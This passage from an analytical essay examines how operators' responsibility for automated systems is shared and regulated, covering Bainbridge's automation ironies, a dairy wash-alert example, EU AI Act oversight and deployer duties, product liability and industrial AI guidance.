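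Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing the rate of computer failures, because operators would stop trusting the system. Lower trust is useful when people work beside a robot they trust too much, but it would do harm at the dairy, because staged false alerts would teach operators to inspect, which they should almost never do. Practising on a simulator or in an announced drill should preserve the skill without misleading operators about how often the real equipment fails.

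### Telling operators how much they contribute

Douer and Meyer's proposal to show operators their share of responsibility could backfire in a similar way. An operator told that their share is zero might stop paying attention. Another might feel insulted and intervene to prove the figure wrong.

There is slight evidence of both reactions. Faas and colleagues' participants felt less responsible when they had no choice, though the experiment did not test whether they would miss errors as a result. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual at night when no managers were present. She relates this to how much people value their skill. She also quotes an earlier observation that people let a computer do most of the work when they had little to do but overrode it much more often when they were busy, so they would intervene more when they had less time to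 think.

Which reaction matters more depends on the plant. The dairy's operators would be following the best policy if they stopped questioning ordinary alerts, while inspecting whenever they had doubts would cost the company about 290,000 NIS a month. In a plant with unreliable alarms, inattention could be the greater danger.

A percentage alone is a poor instruction. With a rule such as "Start the wash unless you know that someone filled the container within the last hour," operators can tell when their knowledge matters and when it doesn't, and managers have a standard they can apply fairly afterwards.

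### Duties that apply whatever the share

A company can't redesign every job as it likes, because the law requires some human oversight. The main example is the EU's AI Act. Its *Article 14* requires suppliers to design a "high-risk" AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, override it, and stop it safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system too much.

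These requirements cover what overseers can do but set no minimum for how much overseers actually contribute. An operator who could overrule every output, but should almost never do so, might meet every requirement even if their calculated share of responsibility is zero.

Article 26, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This comes close to banning the responsibility–authority double bind. It also addresses Bainbridge's concern about training, though not specifically the loss of skill over time. According to the official summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help anyone reconstructing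 an incident.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises how the Act assigns responsibility for automation bias. Suppliers must enable awareness of the bias, but over-reliance also depends on design and on the setting in which people work. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, for instance, but can't stop an employer from leaving one tired person to watch the screens all night.

None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists by purpose, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* explains that the first group includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, so much of the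 AI now in plants could remain exempt for years.

The amendment also narrows what counts as a safety component. AI qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety, but not if it serves only for convenience, automation or quality control. A European dairy's AI for scheduling washes might qualify, even though it automates scheduling, because a failure could let detergent into the milk. An ordinary level alert like the Israeli dairy's would probably not count as AI.

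The amendment also moves AI in machinery into the EU's separate machinery regulation. The European Commission must add requirements to that regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028, that reflect the AI Act's design rules, including those on human oversight. These requirements don't have to reflect Article 26. So where AI is high-risk only because it is part of a machine, the AI Act won't oblige the factory to give overseers authority and training, although general workplace safety law may.

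Product liability law, by contrast, exists to compensate people for harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The manufacturer owes the victim no less if someone else, such as an operator, also contributed to the harm. But a court may reduce the compensation if the victim was partly at fault, so an injured operator's own conduct can still matter.

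Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes property used solely for business. So a dairy couldn't use it to recover the value of spoiled milk from a sensor's manufacturer, and would have to rely on its contract or other law. A customer who fell ill from contaminated milk could claim against the dairy as the milk's producer, whatever the operator's calculated share of responsibility.

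Guidance that isn't legally binding can also assign duties. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries published principles for using AI in industrial control systems. They advise owners of critical infrastructure to keep people involved in important decisions and make sure systems can fail safely. They also warn, much as Bainbridge did 42 years earlier, that reliance on AI can erode the manual skills staff need when the AI fails. A plant could follow the advice about human involvement by adding an approval button, but this would give the person pressing it a duty with almost no influence unless they had independent information and time to use it.
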